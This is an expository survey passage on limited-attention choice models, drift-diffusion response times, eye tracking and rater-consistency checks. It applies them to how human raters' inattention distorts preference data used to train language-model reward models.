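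An 80% chance of detecting a change from 28% to 42%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 180 people at each bonus level. Detecting a change from 37% to 42% would require about 1,500 at each level. The result would also apply only to a screen with a preselected response, and raters who see both texts at once may be more likely to read them.

A cheaper version would add the same long disclaimer to both responses in an ordinary comparison and check whether the win rate changed. It might change because attention shifted, or because the disclaimer is more annoying in a response that already contains the same warning. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know that the disclaimer is equally unwelcome in both responses, and using money was meant to solve that problem.

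## Variables that shift attention but not value

In the tax-form experiment, a bonus could change both whether people compared the responses and which one they preferred, so the developer had to keep the bonuses equal to separate the two effects. An attention shifter would avoid this problem because it changes what people notice but not what the options are worth to them. The assumption that a variable does not affect value is an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the variable from the part of the model that describes value.

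### Advertising for computers

Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used advertising as a variable that shifts attention. In 1998, the 15 largest manufacturers were introducing about 200 new personal computers a year, so few buyers can have known them all. In Goeree's model, the probability that a household knows of a computer depends on how heavily the manufacturer advertised it, how long it has been on sale, and what the household reads and watches. The household then chooses among the computers it knows of, or buys none. Price and processor speed affect that choice, but advertising does not. Processor speed has no effect on whether the household knows of a computer.

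Suppose an advertising campaign doubles a computer's sales, from 2% to 4% of households. If advertising only informs people, the share of households that know of the computer must have roughly doubled. As in Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's insurance model, we can infer the proportional change in awareness but not its level. In Goeree's model, the level comes partly from the formulas assumed for awareness and utility.

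Goeree estimated markups of about 19% over production costs, compared with 5% under models with full information. A buyer who knows of just a few computers can't switch to the others when a price rises, so manufacturers can charge more than expected from the number of rival products.

The exclusion restriction fails if advertising also changes tastes. In the example, awareness might have stayed at, say, 20% while the campaign made the computer more attractive, so that a fifth of the households that knew of it bought it instead of a tenth. Sales would still have doubled. In their analysis of chocolate bars, Crawford and colleagues let advertising change how much a consumer values a bar as well as whether they consider it. Goeree argues, plausibly, that established computer makers had less need to build a brand than to spread information about new products, but sales figures can't confirm this.

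Goeree tested for a different problem, that people who already plan to buy a computer might seek out media that advertise computers. The test used subscription prices as a source of variation in what people read and watched that was unrelated to those plans. It found no sign of this problem for newspapers, magazines or cable television, but it only addresses who sees the advertisements and doesn't show how the advertisements affect them.

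A change to a rating screen can also shift both attention and value. Bolding the dose may get more raters to read it, but may also make the answer look better organised.

### When everyone should prefer the same option

Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, begin with the opposite kind of variable, one that changes value but not attention. They study households choosing an insurance deductible, the part of a loss that the household pays itself. Suppose there are two policies. Every household considers the one with the low deductible, but only a share φ also considers the cheaper one with the high deductible. Then

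P(high deductible chosen at price level x) = φ × F(x)

where F(x) is the share of households that would prefer the high deductible at that price level. If prices vary so widely that at one extreme every household would prefer it, F(x) is 1 there, and the share choosing it equals φ. Dividing the shares at other prices by φ then gives F(x). Economists call variation this wide "large support".

If prices never reach that extreme, φ lies between the largest observed share and 1. The argument also holds only if attention is unrelated to preferences. If cautious households are less likely to look at the high deductible, each observed share depends on two unknowns, and identification fails unless the relationship between caution and attention is restricted, for example to a single jump at a certain level of caution.

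Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to 7,736 households choosing among five deductibles for car collision insurance. They estimate that all households considered the $1,000 deductible and 92% considered the $500 one, but few considered the $250 one, which would have been the most common choice if households had considered all five. Assuming almost full consideration lowered the estimate of average risk aversion by about a third. A household would pay $431 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 at the original estimate, but $300 at the lower one.

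They also describe a study of vending machines by Kawaguchi, Uetake and Watanabe that relaxes Goeree's restriction by letting advertising affect tastes as well as attention. The study instead assumes that everyone considers a drink once its advertising is intense enough.

A developer could apply the large-support argument by showing raters a good answer next to a broken one, such as a string of random words. Nobody who looks at both would prefer the random words. If the random words still win 4% of the time, and raters who aren't looking choose either answer with equal probability, then 8% of the choices are made without looking, because half of those choices go to the good answer.

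As with the 95–5 split in the first section, the 8% rate need not hold for subtler differences. Random words are obvious at a glance, so the 8% includes only raters who barely looked. A wrong dose in the fourth paragraph is harder to notice, so raters who skim miss it too.

The formula η + βΔ leads to the same conclusion. With no default and any fixed β above zero, the broken answer's share approaches zero as the value gap grows. A floor of 4% therefore shows how often β is close to zero, but not how large β is the rest of the time.

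Estimating inattention from how often raters choose a broken answer also requires that inattentive raters choose each answer half the time. Suppose they tend to click on the longer answer, and the broken one is short, so they choose it only a fifth of the time. A 4% share for the broken answer would then mean that 20% of raters were inattentive, rather than 8%.

### When the range of values is limited

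Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, compares two broad models. In one, people consider every option, and each option's appeal is a known value plus a random amount that can follow almost any distribution. In the other, people also overlook some options, and what they overlook may be related to their tastes but not to the known values. If the differences in known value stay within a finite range, the two models fit exactly the same data, so distinguishing them requires differences without limit.

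Overlooking an option has the same effect on choices as disliking it so much that nothing in the range could make up for it. The 4% who chose the random words may have overlooked the good answer, or they may have had a very strong private reason for their choice. Bradley–Terry makes the second explanation very unlikely, since at a value gap of 10 it gives the worse answer less than 0.01% of the votes. But a full-consideration model in which large errors are more common can match the 4%.

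Testing even worse answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the good answer's share never rises above 96%. For any finite range of values, the probability that raters consider the good answer could be anything from 96% to 100%. Allen proves that this interval doesn't shrink to a point as the range widens, although the probability would be exactly 96% if the range were unlimited. The estimate of 8% coin flips therefore depends on the judgement that nobody who looks at both answers prefers the random words. That judgement is easy for random words but harder for subtler flaws.

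Allen's models give the same bounds on what people would choose after a change in known values, such as a price change, and the same estimate of how much people would benefit, so neither depends on which model is correct. Suppose a response improves by 0.25 for everyone and its share rises from 70% to 75%. The average benefit is about 0.18, which is the improvement multiplied by the response's average share as it improves. People who would have chosen it anyway gain the full 0.25, people who switch to it gain part of that, and people who still don't choose it gain nothing, whether they overlooked it or disliked it.

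Under full consideration, drawing people's attention to an option can't benefit them, because they have already considered it. Under limited consideration, the average benefit could be zero or arbitrarily large, because there is no limit on how much someone might like an option they have never considered. Choice shares don't narrow this range unless the option's share gets arbitrarily close to 100% at some value.

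A developer faces a similar problem when deciding whether to pay raters to read more carefully. The developer can't tell from the votes already collected whether closer reading would change nothing or reveal that raters have been missing something disastrous. Allen concludes that putting a finite bound on the benefit requires further assumptions or richer data, such as choices from different menus or a variable that shifts only attention.

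### Assuming a minimum number of options

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, make a much weaker assumption about attention, namely only that everyone considers at least some minimum number of options. What people overlook can depend on their preferences in any way. A household that considers at least three of five deductibles overlooks at most two, so it must choose one of its three favourites. This limits which preferences could have produced the data. For example, if 65% of households choose the $500 deductible, it must be among the three favourites of at least 65% of them.

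They applied this to 111,890 households that had bought car collision insurance, and found that at least 76% must have overlooked some deductibles for their choices to make sense. The $200 deductible was especially puzzling. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 costs the same as lowering it from $200 to $100, but the second reduction adds twice as much cover. A household willing to pay for the first reduction should therefore want the second too, and a household that isn't willing should stay at $250. Yet 15.2% of households chose $200, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Choosing $200 would make sense if, for example, the sales agent hadn't quoted the option that was better for that household.

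The method gives wide bounds on preferences. On average, households would pay between $162 and $407 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000, and at least a quarter may be indifferent to risk. The low end suggests that earlier studies may have found strong risk aversion partly because they assumed households had considered every deductible. In the study of 7,736 households, however, allowing for limited consideration raised the estimate of risk aversion. Whether the correction raises or lowers the estimate depends on which options the analyst thinks people overlooked.

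These findings also depend on the assumption that households care only about prices, deductibles and the risk of a claim. The bounds remained informative when the researchers added small random errors to utility. But when the errors had a standard deviation of half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, they could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk.

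With pairs, the minimum consideration-set size can only be one or two. A minimum of two means everyone considers both options, and a minimum of one gives no bound. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that the analyst can instead assume an upper limit on the share of people who consider only one option. Suppose response a wins 70% of the votes and at most 10% of raters consider only one response. Then at most 10% of raters would change their vote after considering both, so between 60% and 80% prefer a.

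The majority is certain to be right only if fewer than 20% of raters consider just one response. Komarova's 40-point threshold allows much more inattention because it rests on the assumption that attention is unrelated to how raters value the responses. Here, the raters who consider only a may be the ones who would have preferred b.

### Making the same options harder to understand

In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) used an online experiment to create an attention shifter that is easier to defend than advertising. They asked 2,135 people to choose from menus of up to five lotteries or keep a preselected sure payment of 12 tokens. To find out each lottery prize, people had to work through a string of two-digit additions and subtractions, with a length of five, three or one depending on the version. Everyone faced the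 same menus in all three versions, starting with the hardest, and was paid for one randomly chosen task. Since the prizes were the same in each version, preferences had no obvious reason to change.

People kept the sure payment more often when the arithmetic was harder. Using all 12,297 choices, Aguiar and colleagues rejected the standard model in which people consider every option. They could not reject a logit attention model in which the mix of preferences is the same in every version. Under that model, they estimate that up to 24% of people may have missed their best option in the hard version, compared with 17% in the medium version and 4% in the easy one.

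The full-consideration model fitted the choices from either the hard or the easy version alone, but the two fits implied different preferences over the same lotteries. An analyst with data from only one version could have mistaken the effects of inattention for tastes.

The estimated percentages depend on the logit attention model, which gave the wrong ranking in the earlier search-engine shopper example. Everyone also saw the hard version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also used larger menus and a default option, whereas forced pairwise comparisons offer only two options and no default.

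Keeping preferences fixed is not enough to identify them. In *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, Kashaev and Aguiar (2021) prove that if attention can vary freely, any choices from any collection of menus are compatible with a stable mix of preferences. A developer who changes the rating screen therefore also has to assume something about how the change affects attention.

### Changing the rating screen

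The formula log odds = η + βΔ is one such assumption. Changing the screen may alter the default tendency η, the attention multiplier β, or both, but it should not alter the value gap Δ, because the responses are the same.

The simplest change is to swap the order of the responses. Suppose a wins 75% of the time on the left and 60% on the right, which gives log odds of 1.10 and 0.41. If β is the same in both positions, half the difference (0.35) is the effect of being on the left. The average (0.75) removes this effect, but it still includes any default that belongs to the response itself, such as one due to its length, which swapping doesn't change. If length contributes 0.90 to a's log odds, then βΔ is −0.15, and b is the better response.

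Order swaps may also help show whether another change has affected attention. Aguiar and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose the lottery listed immediately after the sure payment, and that this effect grew as the arithmetic got harder. If a shorter time limit makes position matter more to raters, it has probably reduced their attention to the content.

To change β, a developer could randomly assign raters either 20 seconds or two minutes per comparison. Suppose option a wins 60% of the votes with 20 seconds and 70% with two minutes. If there is no default, the log odds rise from 0.41 to 0.85, so the extra time multiplies β by about 2.1. But many different value gaps would still fit these votes.

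| Value gap Δ | β with 20 seconds | β with two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1.69 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 4.24 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

More votes would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but would not provide evidence for one row over another. With 1,000 votes at each time limit, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 3.0.

A default makes even the ratio uncertain. If a default of 0.20 favours a at both time limits, the value-dependent parts of the log odds are about 0.21 and 0.65, and the ratio is about 3. Subtracting one log odds from the other removes the default and leaves the value gap multiplied by the increase in β. If the extra time increases β by the same amount in every pair, the developer can then compare value gaps across pairs but still can't determine their absolute sizes.

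This subtraction works only if the default stays the same, and rational inattention suggests that it won't. In the earlier example of raters who expect longer responses to be better, halving the cost of information from 2 to 1 lowered the longer response's share from 97% to 96% even when it was better. A developer who assumed a fixed default would see the share fall as attention rose and wrongly conclude that the longer response was worse.

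A time limit may also change what raters want. Someone in a hurry may prefer a short answer because it is quicker to read, just as an advertisement may make a computer more attractive as well as better known. Raters who are shown a critique may defer to it or give too much weight to the flaw it points out.

A change in β alone can't explain some voting patterns. If a wins 60% of the votes when raters have 20 seconds but only 40% when they have two minutes, the ratio of the log odds is negative, which is impossible without a default because β can't be negative. Raters may have relied on a default when hurried, found a flaw when they had more time, or wanted different things under the two time limits.

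To turn ratios into value gaps, the developer has to fix the scale. One way is to use raters who can be expected to notice everything relevant, such as specialists with plenty of time and verified facts about both responses. If they split 90–10 and we set their β to 1, the value gap is 2.20. With no default, β for the ordinary raters is then 0.18 with 20 seconds and 0.39 with two minutes. This works only if specialists and ordinary raters want the same things from a response. The developer can't replace the specialists by giving ordinary raters more time until their votes stop changing, because those raters may still not know enough to recognise a wrong dose.

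The other possibility is to use a pair with a known value gap, such as two identical responses with a $1 bonus attached to one, and measure how much the bonus changes the log odds. But raters may notice every bonus and still skim the text, so the β for money could be much higher than the β for content. A better anchor would be a difference in the text itself that has a known value and is as hard to notice as the differences the developer wants to measure.

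## Response times, gaze and repeated answers

A developer who uses an attention shifter has to collect new comparisons under changed conditions. The rating software can also record more about each ordinary comparison, such as how long the rater took, where they looked, and whether they give the same answer when asked again. Response times are the easiest of these to collect, and psychologists have a well-tested model of what information they add to the choice.

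### Evidence and caution

In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, a person keeps a running tally of evidence while deciding. Call the two responses A and B, since the usual letter for the bound in this model is a. The tally starts at zero and drifts towards A at an average rate v (towards B if v is negative), while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater chooses A when the tally reaches the bound a, and B when it reaches −a. Cautious raters have a high bound. The choice probability is

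P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward difference of 2va. Only the product of v and a can be estimated from choices alone, so a person who weighs weak evidence patiently can have the same choice probabilities as one who weighs strong evidence hastily.

Decision times separate the two. The tally moves by v per unit of time on average, so its average value at the moment of choice is v times the mean decision time. That average must also equal a times the difference between the shares choosing A and B, because the tally always stops at a or −a. The difference between the shares is tanh(va), which gives

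mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

or a² if v is zero. Choices thus reveal v times a, and dividing the difference between the shares by the mean time gives v divided by a. Together they determine both numbers.

Suppose two pairs both split 60–40, but raters take four times as long over the first.

| Pair | Share choosing A | Mean decision time | Evidence rate v | Bound a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
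| First | 60% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Second | 60% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

A Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a reward difference of 0.41. The response times show that the evidence in the second pair is twice as strong and that raters decided after gathering half as much of it.

### Noticing and valuing

The rate v depends on how much better A is and on how much of that difference the rater notices. If we write v = gΔ, where Δ is the value gap and g is the gain with which raters turn value into evidence, the log odds become 2agΔ. The attention multiplier β is then 2ag, so it reflects both the rater's caution, a, and how much the rater notices, g. Response times let us separate out a, but not g from Δ.

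In the first pair, v is 0.20, which could come from a value gap of 0.20 with a gain of 1, or a gap of 2.0 with a gain of 0.1. The small gap might be between two sound answers, one slightly better organised, while the large gap might come from a wrong dose in one answer that the person choosing barely notices. Both cases produce a 60–40 split and a mean time of 0.99. More detailed timing data wouldn't distinguish them, because in this model the whole distribution of choices and times depends only on v and a.

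If the gain is the same for every pair, the ratio of two pairs' rates equals the ratio of their value gaps, even when raters are more cautious about one pair than the other. If the second pair's rate is twice the first's, its value gap is also twice as large. But a constant gain is implausible when some pairs differ in their formatting and others in their fourth paragraph.

Response times could still help interpret an experiment that changes the rating screen. If the same pair gets a more decisive split under a longer time limit, β has risen, but we can't tell from the split alone whether raters noticed more or just waited for more evidence. The value gap is the same under both limits, so a higher v would suggest that they noticed more, and a higher a with the same v would suggest that they waited for more evidence.

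The results above concern decision time, but software records total response time, which also includes reading. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that in language tasks this extra time may depend on the text. If reading adds one unit of time to each pair in the table and the analyst doesn't subtract it, the estimated rates fall to 0.14 and 0.18, and the second pair's evidence looks 26% stronger instead of twice as strong. When the two answers are several paragraphs long, reading may take up most of the recorded time.

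### Dropping the assumption about noise

Bradley–Terry and the drift-diffusion model both assume a particular form of noise. Without such an assumption, a majority doesn't show which option people value more on average. Suppose that in 70% of comparisons the rater's impression favours A by 0.5, and in the other 30% it favours B by 3. A wins 70% of the votes, but the average impression favours B by 0.55.

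Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can be used to recover preferences. They assume that people choose faster when the difference between the options seems larger to them. Option A is then better on average if the number of people who have chosen A is never lower than the number who have chosen B, and is higher at some point.

The proof uses the fact that the choices made before a given moment are those in which the impression exceeded a certain size. If A leads at every moment, then impressions above any given size favour A at least as often as B, so the average impression must favour A. In the example, B's votes come in first because the impressions behind them are stronger. The condition therefore fails, and the 70% majority does not establish which option the average impression favours.

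In the 2018 working-paper version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between options that nobody compared directly. If the noise has the same distribution in every pair, response times can also predict how often people would choose each option. Data from standard random-utility and drift-diffusion models always satisfy the condition.

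However, the result concerns raters' impressions, which leave out whatever the raters missed. Suppose 80% of raters choose the friendlier response A within 20 seconds, while the other 20% check the dose in A, find it wrong and choose B after a minute. A leads at every moment, so the theorem implies that raters prefer A on average. But the slow minority is right, and the majority chose quickly because they didn't check the dose.

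### Learning rewards from response times

Response times help most when nearly everyone agrees. With a bound of 1, an evidence rate of 2 gives A 98.2% of the votes and a rate of 4 gives it 99.97%. A developer would need many votes to tell these shares apart, but the mean decision time falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 increases A's share from 55% to 60% but reduces the mean time by only 1%.

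Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, built an estimator on this principle. It codes each choice as 1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time, which gives v/a. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three datasets, simulated further choices from the fitted models, and tried to find each person's favourite option within a fixed total time. Adding decision times reduced the error rate in all three datasets. Using full response times instead of decision times made little difference, but none of the datasets involved comparing long texts.

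In a separate simulation with artificial data, decision times added little when preferences were weak. This makes them less useful for finding hidden flaws, because a flaw that raters barely notice also produces weak evidence. The mean decision time is then close to a², whether the gap between the options is small or is large but barely noticed.

Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to neural-network reward models. When choices are the only data, the error in a linear reward model grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because large reward differences produce nearly unanimous choices. With response times, the error grows only polynomially. Their training method also tolerates small errors in predicted response times. It beat training on choices alone on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times using an existing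 scoring model and a diffusion process. The test therefore shows that the method works when the drift-diffusion model is true, but not whether the model describes people rating images.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers a model that must adapt to a new type of rater from a few examples. It proves that preference labels alone aren't always enough for this, but that labels with response times are. The proof assumes that every rater has the same known bound, which means that raters don't differ in caution.

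*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the bound, although it still assumes that all raters share it. The method addresses the problem that reward models count every vote equally, however much the rater cares. Suppose the bound is 1, three-quarters of raters mildly prefer A (rate v = 0.5) and a quarter strongly prefer B (v = −2). A wins 55% of the votes, but the average rate is −0.125, which favours B.

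To recover that average, Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. Multiplying a rater's choice, coded as 1 or −1, by this weight gives a number whose expected value is that rater's v. Each number is very noisy, but the average of these numbers over many anonymous raters converges to the average v, even if each rater answers only once. The weights depend on the bound. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, because very fast answers become rarer as the bound rises.

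They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate's cosine similarity to the target (1 means the two point in the same direction) was about 0.998, against 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. That is a real improvement, but Bradley–Terry was already close. An earlier paper, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), also found that response times mattered for estimating preferences between earlier and later payments.

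The average preference is the wrong target if the quarter who strongly prefer B have spotted an error that the others missed. The same problem arises with average utility in the section on overlooked features.

Real response times from people comparing language-model answers have been less useful so far. *ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by apparent preference strength and trains the reward model to reproduce that ranking. In simulations, it matched Bradley–Terry's performance with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset in which each pair of answers was judged by four crowdworkers from a pool of 227, ranking each worker's comparisons by speed worked poorly. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four workers agreed raised the score on a standard test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Ranking them by whether workers called their preference "clear" or "slight"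 raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times may be a poor measure of how long they took to decide. Agreement between workers can also mislead, because four people who all miss the same wrong dose will agree perfectly.

### Judging rotated bars

Xing looked for the same patterns in a task with known right answers, using data that Tavares and colleagues had collected. Across 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two rotated bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the size of the gap, from zero to three levels, was known exactly.

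Across all participants, each extra level of difference added 1.14 to the log odds of a correct choice, but estimates for individuals ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one level, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%. Xing points out that this estimate combines attention, effort and eyesight. It also includes caution, and a drift-diffusion analysis of response times could show how much of the sixfold range comes from caution.

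A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap between them. A single response time carried more information about the size, 0.035 bits, but fully identifying one of four sizes can take up to 2 bits. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, but a developer would have to average many response times to learn much about one pair.

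Xing concludes that a developer can use response times to tell a near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't establish this. Both bars were in plain view, so participants were unlikely to overlook a large gap, and a slow answer usually meant a small one. In the drift-diffusion model, a large gap with a low gain produces the same slow, uncertain choices as a small gap. Another limitation, which Xing acknowledges, is that the task tested perception rather than preference.

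### Where people look

At a given gap, each extra second participants spent looking at one bar rather than the other also went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as the increase for a full level of quality. Looking longer at an option may make people more likely to choose it, which would make gaze part of the default tendency η. But people may also look longer at the option they are already leaning towards, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

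Researchers can also use gaze to test whether people accurately report what they considered. In *Seen but not considered?* (Edenbrandt, Lagerkvist and colleagues, 2022), 104 people in Denmark each made 40 choices among nine kinds of minced meat while a camera tracked their eyes. The products appeared in random positions on a grid, with their prices, carbon footprints and animal welfare ratings. Afterwards, participants said which kinds they had considered.

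The researchers measured visual attention by the share of time a person spent on each product and how late in the decision they last looked at it. By these measures, about a third of participants first narrowed the nine products to a smaller set. The measures often did not match what people said, and many of the products that people said they had not considered received more visual attention.

Edenbrandt and colleagues suggest that people's statements about which options they considered partly measure preference. Someone who looked carefully at pork and decided against it may later say that they hadn't considered it. An analyst who then removed pork from that person's consideration set would discard evidence that they disliked it. Similarly, a rater who skips an item and says "I didn't consider that one" may mean that it was bad.

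Gaze data can show that a rater missed an error, but not that they noticed it. A rater who never looked at a response's fourth paragraph can't have noticed a wrong dose there, but one who did look may still not have recognised that the dose was wrong.

An upper limit on the share of raters who noticed a difference can still be useful. In the 70–30 split from the first section, raters who miss the difference flip a fair coin. If the only relevant difference is in the fourth paragraph and eye-tracking shows that 40% of raters never looked at it, at most 60% noticed the difference. The value gap must then be at least 1.61, nearly twice the Bradley–Terry estimate of 0.85. Scrolling data could provide a cruder limit when raters must scroll to see the paragraph.

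### Asking the same question twice

Another inexpensive check is to show raters some pairs again and see whether they give the same answer. The results mean different things depending on why the raters disagreed. Each of the five explanations below would produce a 70–30 split.

| Explanation of the split | Raters who give the same answer twice |
|---|---|
| Everyone finds A slightly better but judges with fresh noise each time | 58% |
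| Everyone prefers A but notices the difference only 40% of the time, at random | 58% |
| The same 40% notice each time and choose A, while the rest flip a coin | 70% |
| 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B | 100% |
| 70% always miss an error in A and 30% always catch it | 100% |

Repeating a comparison can separate lasting differences between raters from momentary noise, but not a close comparison from a hidden difference (the first two rows), or differences in raters' tastes from differences in how much they notice (the last two). These figures also assume that raters don't remember their first answer. If they do, they may repeat it to be consistent.

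Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, applied consistency checks to two existing datasets in which people scored single items instead of choosing between two. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 20% of these pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person saw the model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

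The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real opinion to report, and 32% as preferences made up on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. The researchers inferred these labels from the content of the exchanges. A rater is unlikely to have a strong view about "Hi there!", for example, but the scores don't show what the rater was thinking.

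The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and a person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency therefore doesn't simply average out, and a developer's choice of raters can change what a model learns to refuse.

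Consistent raters' verdicts are not necessarily better. A person who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who rates near the top of the scale has less room to vary. This may explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce better reward models.

They also argue that inattention can't explain all of the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Passing makes random clicking less likely, but attention checks are usually easy to spot, so it is weak evidence that someone read the other questions carefully. Demographic and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting a particular kind of person.

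Consistency checks can't detect that raters interpret a question differently if each rater keeps to one interpretation. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. The checks also can't detect a rater who overlooks the same kind of error every time, although comparisons with a known answer can.

### What datasets leave out

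Outside researchers can rarely run these checks on existing data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), preference datasets typically contain the prompt, the two responses and the choice. They often include a timestamp, but not always a reliable identifier for the rater. They usually leave out how long the rater had been working, when they took breaks, how much work they had and what they had seen earlier.

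Without rater identifiers, nobody can check whether raters are consistent or estimate how careful each one is. Identifiers are also needed to estimate response times from timestamps. If a timestamp records when a rater submitted an answer, the time since that rater's previous submission gives only an upper limit on the response time, because it may also include reading, writing a justification or taking a break.

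Work history matters because the same person may rate differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress or fatigue could change what raters reward, and that averaging across raters would not remove the effect if many of them work under the same conditions. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't show that it has affected any particular model. In the drift-diffusion model, fatigue might lower a rater's bound, their gain or both, and recording response times over a work shift would help distinguish these possibilities.

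Repeated items are also rare. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because they could find similar items rated by the same person, which is seldom possible in more widely used datasets. MultiPref is unusually complete, with response times, rater identities, stated strength of preference and four judgements per pair. Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times, although recording them would take little extra software. Xing adds that annotation platforms typically record these times already, so the companies that collected some existing datasets may only need to release the times.
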